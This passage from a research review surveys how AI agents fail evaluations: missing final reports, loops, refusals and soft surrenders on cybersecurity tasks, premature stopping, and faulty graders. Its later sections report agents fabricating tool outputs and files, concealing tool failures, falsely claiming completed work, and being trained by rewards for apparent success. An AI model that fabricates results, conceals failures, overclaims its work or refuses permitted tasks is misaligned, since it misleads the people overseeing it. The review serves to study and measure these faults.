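VIGIL's agents had little information about their own success. Desktop agents have more, but they still sometimes fail to stop when they should. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used a GPT-5 agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks, giving it 1,258 commands in 12 applications. At every step the model received a screenshot, a structured list of on-screen controls, and the recent history. It had to output "done" when it had finished.

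GPT-5 fully completed 52.5% of the commands and partially completed another 431. Human annotators found a termination failure in 76 of these partial completions (17.6%). The researchers then ran the same commands with four other models, and the rate across all five was 19.1% (410 of 2,148 partial completions). In one Excel task, the agent created a new sheet as asked but did not output "done". It kept pressing the same button, which added another sheet each time. The missing message therefore hid a success and also led to extra actions that spoiled the result.

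The category also covers agents that stopped too early and agents that repeated an action without making progress, so finished work without a report may account for less than 17.6% of the partial completions. The 76 failures amount to about 6% of all commands. However, the count includes only partial completions, so it could miss agents that did everything correctly but left out "done".

The Excel log is strong evidence that the agent did not detect that it had finished, since it had no reason to create more sheets. InternVL's wandering is harder to interpret. A model might detect that the lamp is on and still not connect that to the instruction to report. Actions alone don't show whether a model failed to detect completion or detected it and failed to act on it.

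### Many instructions and long conversations

The instruction to report is one of many in an agent's prompt. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from agent applications and found that they averaged 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints. Models generally complied less when instructions were longer or had more constraints.

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested how the number of instructions alone affects compliance. They kept each writing task the same, added between one and ten compatible instructions, and checked the replies with code. In one comparison, 57.4% of replies followed every instruction when there were five, and 21.3% did when there were ten.

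Some of this decline occurs because small error rates compound over instructions, as they do over messages. If the errors are independent, a success rate of 57.4% with five instructions implies about 89.5% for each one, which predicts about 33% with ten. The measured rate was lower, at 21.3%, which suggests that the added instructions also made the model less likely to obey each one. In the tests by Harada and colleagues, the average success rate on individual instructions did fall, although much less steeply than the rate for obeying all of them.

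*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) treats this decline as a finding that several studies have replicated. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of the research, describes a test that asked 20 models to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best model included 68% of them. When models were given many words, their errors were mostly omissions, the same type of error as a missing final message.

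A dozen constraints may still be too few to overload a model. In Kutomanov's experiment, GPT-4o mini had to replace words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules, and it could follow about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, but swapping words is much easier than obeying a typical rule in an agent's prompt. Kutomanov notes that the best model in *AGENTIF* fully followed fewer than 30% of the prompts.

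The distance between the instruction to report and the final message may also matter. By the end of a long episode, thousands of tokens of tool output can separate the two. Kutomanov reviews an experiment in which models received formatting requirements over a conversation of up to 20 turns. The models met 81% of the requirements in force at the first turn and 64% of those in force at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average, so part of the difficulty was finding them. However, these requirements were scattered through the conversation, whereas an agent's instruction to report is often in the system prompt, at the beginning. Other research in the review found that models use information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle.

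*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) comes closest to studying missing final messages. Mittal gave three models a writing task with a formatting instruction, then added a second task, such as an arithmetic problem. Compliance fell most for instructions about the end of the reply. DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with instructions to end on an exact phrase fell by 50 points, while all three models still avoided forbidden words almost as well as before. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a ban at every word it writes but must remember an instruction about the ending through hundreds of tokens of other work.

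A version of the prompt with a prominent heading and a closing reminder raised overall compliance to between 90% and 100%. But this version also dropped the original writing task, so the model had less to do, and the reminder may explain only part of the improvement. Compliance with the required endings may also have dropped because a model ended its essay with the required phrase and then answered the added question, so the phrase no longer came at the end of the reply. Each type of instruction had only six test items.

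None of these experiments tested whether an agent sent its terminal message. Competing instructions or a long context could plausibly cause no-report failures, but this is a conjecture. This explanation fits poorly with VIGIL, where the agent received its task at every step and no episode lasted more than 40 steps.

### Prose, surrender and refusal

An agent can also stop using the protocol and write ordinary text. UK AISI studied this in 6,390 logs from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. It labels the models by developer (A or B) and age. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, in which it had to find a hidden string, called a flag, and submit it through a tool. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window, or used 2.5 million tokens. Agents could submit any number of wrong flags, so an agent that had concluded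 it could not find the right one had no accepted way to stop.

Every message in this setup should contain a tool call. Models B1, B2 and B3 each included one in fewer than 75% of their messages, so they often received Inspect's automatic reminder. If a model included a call in 75% of its messages and the omissions were spread evenly, a harness that ended the attempt at the first message without a call would have stopped it after four messages on average. The omissions were probably more common later in an attempt. Models A1, B2 and B3 wrote more long messages as an attempt went on, and they called fewer tools where those messages appeared.

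Many of these messages were what UK AISI calls soft refusals. The agent worked on the task for a while, then declared it impossible, asked the user for more information, or gave the user instructions. UK AISI had GPT-4.1 label every message in a sample of unsolved attempts and found such statements in 20% to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3. Model A1 gave up in a letter that began "My dearest friend", and B2 thanked the user for participating and said goodbye.

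In these logs, agents gave up in prose, but they had not solved the tasks, so the prose did not contain a correct flag. It is less clear why they gave up. The reminders filled up the context window, and UK AISI suspects that this may have made the models perform worse. A model might also give up first and receive the reminders as a result. UK AISI thinks that different wording in the system prompt or the reminders could raise the tool-call rates, but did not test this.

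Model B4 had the most serious problem. In about 30% of its logs, 95% of its messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually submitted as flags. It called the submit tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or roughly 85 times per attempt. Because its tool-call rate was nearly perfect, an evaluator who checked only whether it used its tools would have missed the problem. UK AISI concluded that it could not judge whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

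The newest model from each developer, A4 and B5, showed almost no refusals or surrenders in the sampled logs. But a keyword search found the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" in 10% of B5's logs and a usage-policy notice in 31%. Such refusals may be specific to cybersecurity, where developers train models to turn down some requests.

### Loops

An agent in a loop repeats the same few actions until its budget runs out. The Excel agent looped after finishing its task, but most of the evidence concerns agents that had not finished. *Endless Terminals* (2026) trained small models on command-line tasks, then examined the tasks its best model never solved in TerminalBench 2.0, an outside benchmark. Of the failures, 39% involved loops, 26% ran out of turns, and 49% ended early with a wrong solution. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the categories must overlap.

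The paper measured repetition by dividing the number of different commands an agent issued after its first error by the total issued after that error. The average was 0.49 in successful episodes and 0.18 in failed episodes with loops. Longer episodes give agents more chances to repeat a command, so episode length may explain some of the difference.

Loops cause missing final messages because an agent that repeats itself until it reaches the limit never sends one, but these agents may not have had an answer to report. An agent may repeat a failed command because it has no better idea. In that case, the loop results from a lack of skill at the task, and a reminder to report would only produce a wrong answer or an admission of failure.

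### Endings learned in another environment

Environments differ in how an episode ends, so an agent may end one the way it learned in training when the new environment requires something else. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents from two small Qwen2.5 models, each in one of five text environments, and tested every agent in all five. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the training environment but by only about 3 points on average in the others.

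The SearchQA environment requires the agent to look up information and then issue an "answer" action. The household environment ALFWorld has no such action, and its episodes end when the task is complete or the turns run out, so an agent trained there never practices reporting a result. When Xi and colleagues tested such an agent in SearchQA, it kept sending nearly identical searches and failed.

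That log is consistent with the agent having learned the wrong ending, but Xi and colleagues attribute it to a failure to refine the search terms. Training in ALFWorld also lowered the larger model's average SearchQA score only slightly, from 31.2% to 29.6%. Their error analysis does include a type called "Termination Protocol Failure", so such failures occur in these agents. However, the type combines agents that never issue the ending command with agents that stop too soon, and the study did not test whether training in another environment caused either fault.

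The study has better evidence that habits involving other parts of a protocol can lower an agent's score in a new environment. The grid-world environment BabyAI gives the agent a list of available actions at every step. After the larger model was trained in BabyAI, its score in WebShop, a shopping environment that provides no such list, fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute the fall to the agent's dependence on the list.

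A result in VIGIL may have a similar cause. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a model tuned for robotics, kept the object in view in 94.4% of the open-or-closed episodes but got credit for none of them. It reported only "success" or "fail", never "open" or "closed". Training on tasks that end with a verdict of success or failure would explain this, but *Done, But Not Sure* did not examine the model's training.

The same conjecture could apply to agents that answer in prose. A model trained to finish with a plain reply, as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's agent kits, might write "The machine has 12 user accounts" and stop while the harness is still waiting for the required submit call. To test this, researchers would have to train copies of one model to end tasks in different ways and run them all under the same protocol.

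## Wrong answers in a valid final message

An agent can follow the protocol to the end and still score zero because its answer is marked wrong. Often the agent lacked the skill to do the task, but it may instead have stopped before it finished or checked its work. It may also have found the right answer and lost credit because of how it wrote the answer or how the grader read it. In a table of results, all of these failures look like lack of skill.

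### How the causes differ in the log

The correct count in the user-count task is 12. Three invented runs of the task all end in time with an "ANSWER:" line but score zero.

In one run, the agent does not know that "nobody" is a service account in Linux. It gets a count of 13, gets 13 again with a different command, and submits that answer. The second count repeats the same mistake, so more time would probably not have helped.

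In another run, the agent lists the accounts and notices "nobody" among them. It writes that it should find out what this account is for, then submits 13 without checking, although one more command could have settled the question.

In the last run, the machine prints 12 and the agent submits "ANSWER: 12 accounts", but the grader accepts only digits after the colon.

An evaluator can test these explanations. If a person reads the saved message and finds the answer correct, the answer's form or the grader caused the score of zero. If the agent is told to keep working and corrects its answer, it probably stopped too early. If it gives the same answer again, wrong reasoning is more likely. This second test is imperfect because telling the agent to keep working also hints that its answer was wrong. The causes can also overlap, since an agent may stop early because it misjudges its own work.

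### Stopping too early

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a benchmark of research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Agents can submit work many times, and the best result counts. Agents ended 65.6% of the runs themselves, at a median of 32% of the budget. They claimed that the work was complete in 86.7% of the final messages from these runs and mentioned time in only 3.4%.

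Zheng and colleagues tested whether more work would have raised the score by looking at other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment and were still going. Those runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. On FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, they gained 7.2 points.

The agents tended to stop just after submitting work. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop set a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs. The current score did not predict stopping. The agents' claims of completion therefore seem to depend more on having just submitted something than on its quality.

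AutoLab's tasks have no single right answer, so "too early" is a matter of degree, and an evaluator may reasonably decide that five more points are not worth several more hours. *DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can deploy research software, and its verifier passes or fails each run. The table divides each model's 51 runs by who ended them.

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Of these, failed | Runs a limit ended | Of these, failed |
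|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 5 (20%) | 26 | 22 (85%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 | 12 (39%) | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 28 | 15 (54%) | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Grok-4.20 | 32 | 28 (88%) | 19 | 17 (89%) |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 45 | 42 (93%) | 6 | 5 (83%) |

When DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended a run itself, it had usually succeeded. Grok-4.20 failed about as often when it chose to stop as when a limit stopped it, so its choice to stop was almost no evidence of success. GPT-5.4-Mini ended 42 of its 47 failed runs itself. These counts alone don't show whether an agent skipped its checks or ran them and misread the results. VIGIL's false reports of success are ambiguous in the same way.

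A better prompt may not be enough to keep an agent working. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), agents tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write their report after one shallow pass. Rewording the prompt changed where they began, but they still stopped after one pass. The researchers then moved the decision to stop into a program outside the agent. In one run, this program blocked the agent from stopping because its candidate scored within noise of the baseline, and the search continued.

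More work does not always improve an answer. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They replayed each run, saved the agent's patch (its changes to the code) after every command, and scored the saved patches with tests that the agent never saw. This let them compare each submitted patch with the one the agent would have submitted if it had stopped when its own tests passed.

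After its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average. In a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent, it then submitted the patch it already had in 80% to 87% of these runs. Yang and colleagues break the effect of an earlier stop into three factors:

change in success rate = −*r* × *u* × *δ*

Here *r* is the share of runs that the stopping rule ends, *u* is the share of those runs in which the agent would later have changed its patch, and *δ* is the share of those changes that would repair the patch minus the share that would break it. If a rule ends 80% of runs, the agent would have changed its patch in 10% of those, and *δ* is 20%, then stopping lowers the share of runs that end with a correct patch by 1.6 percentage points.

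The effect of stopping early depends on the agent and its harness. It lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score by 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent and by 2.8 points in SWE-agent, which has a review step before submission. The drop was larger in SWE-agent mainly because the agent changed its patch after a passing test in 40% of the stopped runs, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping earlier would have raised its score.

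### PaperBench and the right to stop

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, gave agents up to 12 hours to replicate each of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each agent had to write the code and a script that regenerates the results. The evaluators ran the script on a fresh machine, and a language model then graded the submission against a detailed list of requirements.

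In the main setup, BasicAgent, a model could end its own run. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, saying either that they had completed the replication or that they had hit a problem they could not solve. Starace and colleagues therefore built IterativeAgent, which removed the option to finish early and prompted the model to work in small steps. The table gives the average scores in percent.

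| Model | BasicAgent (may stop) | IterativeAgent (must continue) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 | +11.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 | −4.9 |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 | +5.9 |

Claude led o1 by 7.8 points when models could stop, and o1 led Claude by 8.3 points when they could not. The change raised o1's score relative to Claude's by about 16 points, which is more than either model's lead. An evaluator cannot correct for this by adjusting both scores by the same amount, so neither setup alone can establish which model is better at replicating papers.

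The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the option to stop early, because IterativeAgent also had different prompts. Claude seldom stopped early anyway, so preventing it from doing so could help little, and the new prompts may have hurt it. Starace and colleagues suspect that the prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They also suspect that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had kept BasicAgent and removed only its option to stop early, but they did not test this.

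Extra hours probably explain only part of o1's gain. In a longer run with IterativeAgent, o1's score on a few of the papers mostly leveled off after the first hour. On the full benchmark, a 36-hour limit raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. Either o1 had often quit BasicAgent within about an hour, or the instruction to work in small steps made it more productive.

In a newer and cleaner test, Zheng and colleagues used recorded runs to calculate what would have happened if the harness had started a fresh attempt whenever an agent quit, kept the original time limit, and counted the best result. The calculated average scores were 4.4 points higher on AutoLab and 3.5 points higher on FrontierSWE. On AutoLab, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which typically stopped after about a fifth of the budget, gained 13.4 and 7.3 points. Of the 21 pairs among the seven models, 4 changed order, and each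 of those included GPT-5.5 or Gemini.

No model could lose points in this test, because the harness kept the best result from all attempts. When Zheng and colleagues instead scored the final state of the last attempt, restarting lowered the average score by 7.7 points on AutoLab and 8.6 on FrontierSWE. PaperBench grades the agent's final submission, so an agent that must keep working can spoil a good one, which is another possible reason for Claude's loss.

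A fresh attempt also differs from making the same agent continue. Zheng and colleagues cite *Infrathon*, a 2026 benchmark in which researchers pushed agents to keep working after they had declared completion. Scores rose by between 7% and 25%, but in only three selected runs.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless evaluators disclose the harness. The PaperBench reversal supports that position, although changing the harness does not always matter much. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a move from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to another framework, Inspect. On METR's older tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria.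 On a larger, revised set of tasks, the two frameworks gave nearly the same estimates (116 minutes for o3 in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect).

### Right answers that lose credit

In this invented example, six agents finish the user-count task, and three graders read all six messages. The first grader requires exactly "ANSWER: 12", the second takes the last number in the message as the answer, and the third accepts any message that contains "12".

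| Final message | Truly correct | Exact match | Last number | Contains "12" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSWER: 12 | yes | pass | pass | pass |
| ANSWER: 12 accounts | yes | fail | pass | pass |
| ANSWER: twelve | yes | fail | fail | fail |
| ANSWER: 12 (13 with nobody) | yes | fail | fail | pass |
| ANSWER: 13 (12 without nobody) | no | fail | pass | pass |
| ANSWER: 120 | no | fail | fail | pass |
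| Total | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Each grader misjudges three of the six messages, yet the scores range from 17% to 83%. The exact match makes all its errors in one direction, while the errors of the other two graders partly cancel out. A grader's error rate alone therefore does not predict how far it will distort a score. The distortion can also differ between models, because the exact match lowers the score of a model that often adds a unit or a remark more than that of a model that writes bare numbers.

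Numerical answers add the problem of precision. Suppose a paper's code gives an accuracy of 0.8411, 0.8412 and 0.8413 in three reference runs. A grader could accept any value in the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time. For *n* runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, that range is

*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *t* is a constant that depends on *n* and is about 4.30 for three runs. The grader would then accept values from about 0.8407 to 0.8417. It would reject an agent that ran the code correctly and rounded the result to 0.84, and also one that reported it as 84.12 percent. If the three reference runs had agreed exactly, *s* would be zero and only that one value would pass.

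Something similar happened on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce a paper's results from its code. Kirgis and colleagues, citing a 2025 post by Kapoor, report that overly strict intervals for numerical answers led the benchmark to underestimate Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. They also cite a METR post about a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks METR uses for its time estimates. The bug caused Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance to be underestimated by 16%. Both models had done work that deserved credit, so better prompts or more time would not have corrected either score.

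Extraction errors can be harder to notice when the answer is a set of files. Coding agents often use Git, a program that tracks changes to code and lets the user "stage" some changes before saving them permanently. Yang and colleagues found that their own method of extracting patches had left out staged changes, so some agents appeared to have changed less than they had, or nothing at all. The error understated some models' success rates by up to 7 points, and correcting it reversed one of the study's findings. The researchers had compared their scores with those of SWE-bench's official grader, but this didn't reveal the error because both sets of scores were based on the same incomplete patches.

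An agent can lose credit in a similar way on PaperBench by leaving out a required script. A submission with working code but no file called "reproduce.sh" gets zero for every requirement about running the code or matching the results, though it can still earn credit for the code itself.

An agent can also receive conflicting instructions about its answer. Kirgis and colleagues describe a case from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents on many benchmarks in a common harness. The benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible, and the conflict reduced accuracy. Such an agent must disobey one instruction, so a low score is poor evidence that it follows instructions badly.

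The answer key can conflict with the instructions too. In τ-Bench Airline, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and must follow a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues examined all 50 tasks and found faults in 25. In nine, the expected actions did not fit the policy. For example, some keys required the agent to cancel a booking when the policy prohibited it. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading, such as a grader that rejected correct actions.

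Excluding the 25 tasks raised the average score of 13 models, measured as the share of tasks a model solves in all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since half the tasks remained, these averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the excluded ones, which is why the average nearly doubled. That low score is partly a result of how the researchers searched for faulty tasks, because they began with those that agents almost never solved. They checked each task by hand rather than assuming that a hard task was faulty.

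Reviewers can disagree about whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. A team at Amazon separately examined the same tasks and flagged 24, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged. GPT-5, given the logs and rules for judging them, flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the same 25. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have excused agents for failures on 12 tasks that the human reviewers considered sound.

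### Wrong answers that earn credit

A grader can also accept wrong answers, as the rule that looked for "12" anywhere did. A faulty answer key can have the same effect. If the key for an airline task requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent that breaks the policy passes and one that obeys it fails.

Tasks whose correct outcome is no change are especially easy to pass by accident. If a customer demands a refund that the policy forbids, and the grader only compares the final database with the expected one, an agent that politely refuses will pass, but so will one that crashes before it reads the request. Evaluators can measure this effect by running an agent that does nothing and counting the tasks it passes.

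If such an agent passes a share *g* of the tasks, a score of *S* is less impressive than it looks. Let *p* be the share of tasks that a real agent can solve, and suppose it passes the others by accident at the rate *g*. Then

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *g*, so *p* = (*S* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

With *g* at 30%, a score of 40% corresponds to real success on only about 14% of tasks. This correction is rough because an agent that acts wrongly can fail tasks that an idle agent would pass, and could even score lower than the idle agent overall.

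Language models used as graders can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Starace and colleagues compared PaperBench's grader, based on o3-mini, with human experts who had marked the same submissions. The grader was 83% accurate, misjudging about one requirement in six. Random errors will largely cancel out in the total because each paper has many requirements, but a consistent tendency to accept plausible but broken code would favor agents that write it.

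Evaluators can look for overly strict grading by submitting a known correct solution. When Yang and colleagues rebuilt the software environments for 410 SWE-bench tasks, the official solution failed in 39 of them. They excluded those tasks, which even a perfect agent would have failed. This check would not have caught the missing staged changes, because the official solution did not pass through the faulty extraction step. It would also miss a grader that rejects "12 accounts" if the known solution is "12".

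Such faults can remain in a benchmark long after its first results appear. For its 2026 revision, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others. It usually did so because a task had a confusing description or a scoring error, or because an agent could easily pass it without doing the intended work.

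## Results that were never obtained

In one run of the user-count task, the agent wrote "I checked the user list. ANSWER: 5" without running a command. The grader marked the number wrong but did not detect the false claim that the agent had checked the list. To detect such a claim, an evaluator has to compare the final message with the log. The evidence in the log depends on how the false report came about.

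### Observations that the model writes itself

A language model can continue any text, including the parts of the conversation that the harness should write. Suppose an agent writes a counting command and then, instead of ending the message, adds "Output: 14" and "ANSWER: 14". A harness that looks only for the answer line ends the episode and records 14 without running the command. The log then contains 14 in the model's message but no matching tool output.

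Harnesses guard against invented results by stopping the model as soon as it closes a command. METR gave 12 tasks to each of four early agents built on GPT-4 and Claude (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*). Agents sometimes wrote the end-of-command marker in the middle of a sentence, which cut the command off. One failed to build a new agent because it gave the new agent's program the same stop marker as its own harness.

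Agents in the same study also invented results. One had to find new employees at a company and made up names and email addresses. Another had to count the dogs in a picture, decided to train its own image model, and invented a dataset and access keys. A third narrated the steps of a phishing attack without carrying them out. The study ran each agent only once per task, so it can't show how often this happens, and its models are long out of date.

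Later agents have made similar mistakes. According to AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, four Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

An agent can also use real tools to fabricate an observation. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. In one group of tasks, the agent had to download a document that did not exist. On average, the models saved a fake version in 45% of these tasks without indicating in the file or the reply that it was fake. In some logs, the agent then opened its own file and analyzed it as if it had downloaded it. An evaluator who checks only whether some tool output supports the answer will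 miss the fabrication, because reading the fake file produces such output. The evaluator has to trace the file back to the command that created it.

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, found a similar pattern by reading 900 logs by hand, 30 from each of three models on each of ten tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. IBM's Granite 4 Small sometimes put a few invented rows into a database and based its answer on them. In another log, it tried to add 123.45 and 67.89, which look like placeholders, but its code failed with a syntax error. It then successfully ran a "Hello World" program and wrote 191.34, the sum of the two numbers, into the answer file.

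### Tools that return nothing usable

A tool can fail without reporting an error, and the agent then has to notice that the output is useless. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* by asking about invented company systems, such as the balance of an account. The model had to call a tool that never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or gave no value but a false reason for leaving it out. Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest in 14.1% of 688 responses when its prompt told it to base its answer on the tool's output. The table gives the rate for each type of failure.

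| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | success | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | success | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | success | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | success | 14.0% |
| No data | success | 8.1% |
| A response that broke off before the value | success | 3.5% |
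| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Time-out | error | 0.0% |

The 45.3% includes responses that repeated the placeholder as if it were the balance, which most readers would notice, so the model made up a balance less often than that figure implies. The zeros are more informative, because they suggest that this model seldom concealed a failure it had recognized.

Guo and colleagues found much more concealment, even though their broken tools did return error messages. When the agent could not open the file it needed, the 11 models failed to disclose the problem in 62.5% of tasks on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. A likely reason for the difference is that these agents could produce an answer in other ways, by searching the web or, in many tasks, by picking from a list of options. In another group of tasks, a readable file with a similar name was next to the unreadable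 one, and the models used it without saying so in 53.6% of cases. The log then shows an error for one file name followed by a successful read of another.

### Protocols that demand an answer

If the agent in the user-count task cannot read the account file, the protocol still requires "ANSWER:" and a number. An honest agent would have to break the protocol to explain the problem.

Guo and colleagues tested this effect by removing fixed answer formats, such as multiple choice or code-only replies. The share of failures that the models did not disclose fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5 and from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. The fixed formats therefore caused some of the concealment, and a model that follows formats more strictly could look less honest for that reason alone. But even when these models were free to explain their failures, they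 did not disclose about half of them or more.

Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. One of these, CrewAI's, had the firmest demand for a final answer of the prompts they tested, and 24.7% of responses under it were dishonest. They ran CrewAI's prompt under a different procedure, so they could not compare this rate directly with the 14.1%.

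An agent may also answer a different question from the one it received. Roig asked DeepSeek V3.1 for figures about a company that was not in the database, where the expected answer was 0. When its search returned nothing, the model sometimes used a company with a similar name instead, so the log contains an empty search result followed by a query for another name. DeepSeek often mentioned the substitution in its reasoning, but a grader that reads only the number would miss it.

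Models also guess when nothing forces them to. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which does not penalize a model for declining to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guesses on, out of those it does not answer correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the ranking on the firm's *All evaluations*, at 1%. The next two models had rates of 12% and 13%, so all the others guessed on at least 13% of such questions.

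This test uses questions rather than agent tasks, so it can't show how often a model would invent the output of a failed command. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows the answers, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

### Actions that agents claim but never take

Agents also make false claims when their tools work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review sets of files small enough to fit in each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left out at least one file entirely. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, it claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

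Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates do not apply to agents in general.

Agents sometimes claim to have taken actions that they could not have taken. In *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (2025), the research lab Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. The log of such a conversation contains the claim and a supposed result, but no tool call.

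In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar claims in chat assistants. They sent 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools, 45.9% of replies failed. In 37.2%, the model promised to do something it could not do, and in 8.7% it claimed to have already done so, for example by saying it had set a reminder. When the models had a memory tool, they still claimed in 10.4% of replies to have saved a preference when they had not called the tool.

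GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its replies without tools, and it made no false claim of action in 5,860 replies across all setups. It also judged those replies, so its figures are less certain. Tang and colleagues compared its judgments of the open models with those of human annotators and found that it flagged too many replies. Even if it was wrong in every such disagreement, at least 31.5% of the open models' replies without tools failed.

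False claims are harder to measure in ordinary use. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found that final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. The reports were therefore incomplete, as any summary must be. They also had a language model judge whether the log supported the agent's claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they rejected, so they drew no conclusion about how often the reports were false.

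*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports the same problem on benchmarks where the final state of the environment shows whether the agent succeeded. Agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failed runs on some customer-service tasks, compared with 3% in a telecom domain where the simulated customer could also take actions. Language-model judges were poor at finding the false claims, scoring at most 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because they relied on confident closing words. A simple detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

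### Training that rewards the appearance of success

A possible cause of such claims is that training rewarded them. Suppose a model earns 1 point when it reports success and the grader accepts the report, loses *c* points when the grader rejects it, and earns *a* points for honestly admitting failure. If the grader accepts a false report with probability *q*, lying earns more on average when

*q* > (*a* + *c*) / (1 + *c*)

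If *a* and *c* are both zero, even a small chance of fooling the grader makes a false report the better choice. If *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, a false report is the better choice only if the grader accepts more than 75% of them. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned points, so the model does not need to calculate any of this.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure.

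Later OpenAI models still make such claims in some settings. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 disclosed the problem every time the document did not exist, but when the download tool was missing, it failed to disclose this in 72.5% of tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models tested by Smyth and colleagues falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Training a model to admit one kind of failure therefore does not seem to make it admit every kind.

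Smyth and colleagues suggest another explanation, which does not require a grader that accepts false reports. If the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported, training never distinguished between doing the work and claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on tasks where the work is tedious but the claim is still easy to make. They did not test either explanation. An evaluator could not tell which was correct from the log of a single episode, because the same false sentence would appear in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards.

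### Misreading the log

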